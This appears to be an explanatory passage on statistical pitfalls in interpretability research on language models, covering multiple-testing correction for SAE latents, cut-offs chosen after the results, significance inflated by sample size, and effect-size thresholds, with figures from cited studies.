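A correction for multiple testing removes chance matches, but the latents that pass can still be tracking something other than the feature of interest. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for SAE latents in GPT-2 small that were more active when the model failed the name-completion task. Of 24,576 latents, 146 passed a strict correction. The strongest was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes, but it responded to the word "keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned "the keys" and on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the latent reduced the number of correct answers on those 45 prompts from three to two. In four new sets of prompts, a different latent ranked first each time.

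Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results is also a form of multiple testing. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which studies the much larger Gemma 4 31B, tests whether four heads chosen by ablation also rank highly among 192 heads on a measure of copying. All four were in the top 38, which had a 0.0013 probability of happening by chance. With other cut-offs, the probability ranged from 0.0006 for the top 31 to 0.28 for the top 15. Correcting for a search over three cut-offs and three measures raised the top-38 probability from 0.0013 to 0.013.

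Significance also depends on the amount of data. A latent with a z of 1 on 200 texts would have a z of about 10 on 20,000 texts, even though its response to French would be no stronger. In the dead-salmon paper's test on Pythia-160M, probes predicted the locations of places from their names. By the last layers, the improvement in R² over versions with randomized layers was modest, but it amounted to about 25 standard deviations because the randomized versions differed very little from one another.

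A baseline can show that a feature's effect is real, but calling the effect strong also requires deciding how large an effect matters. For a study of which features a model needs, the threshold might be a rise in loss of 0.01 nats per token. A feature is strong by that standard if its whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, and weak if the whole interval lies below it, even if the effect is highly significant. If the interval includes the threshold, the feature can't yet be classified.
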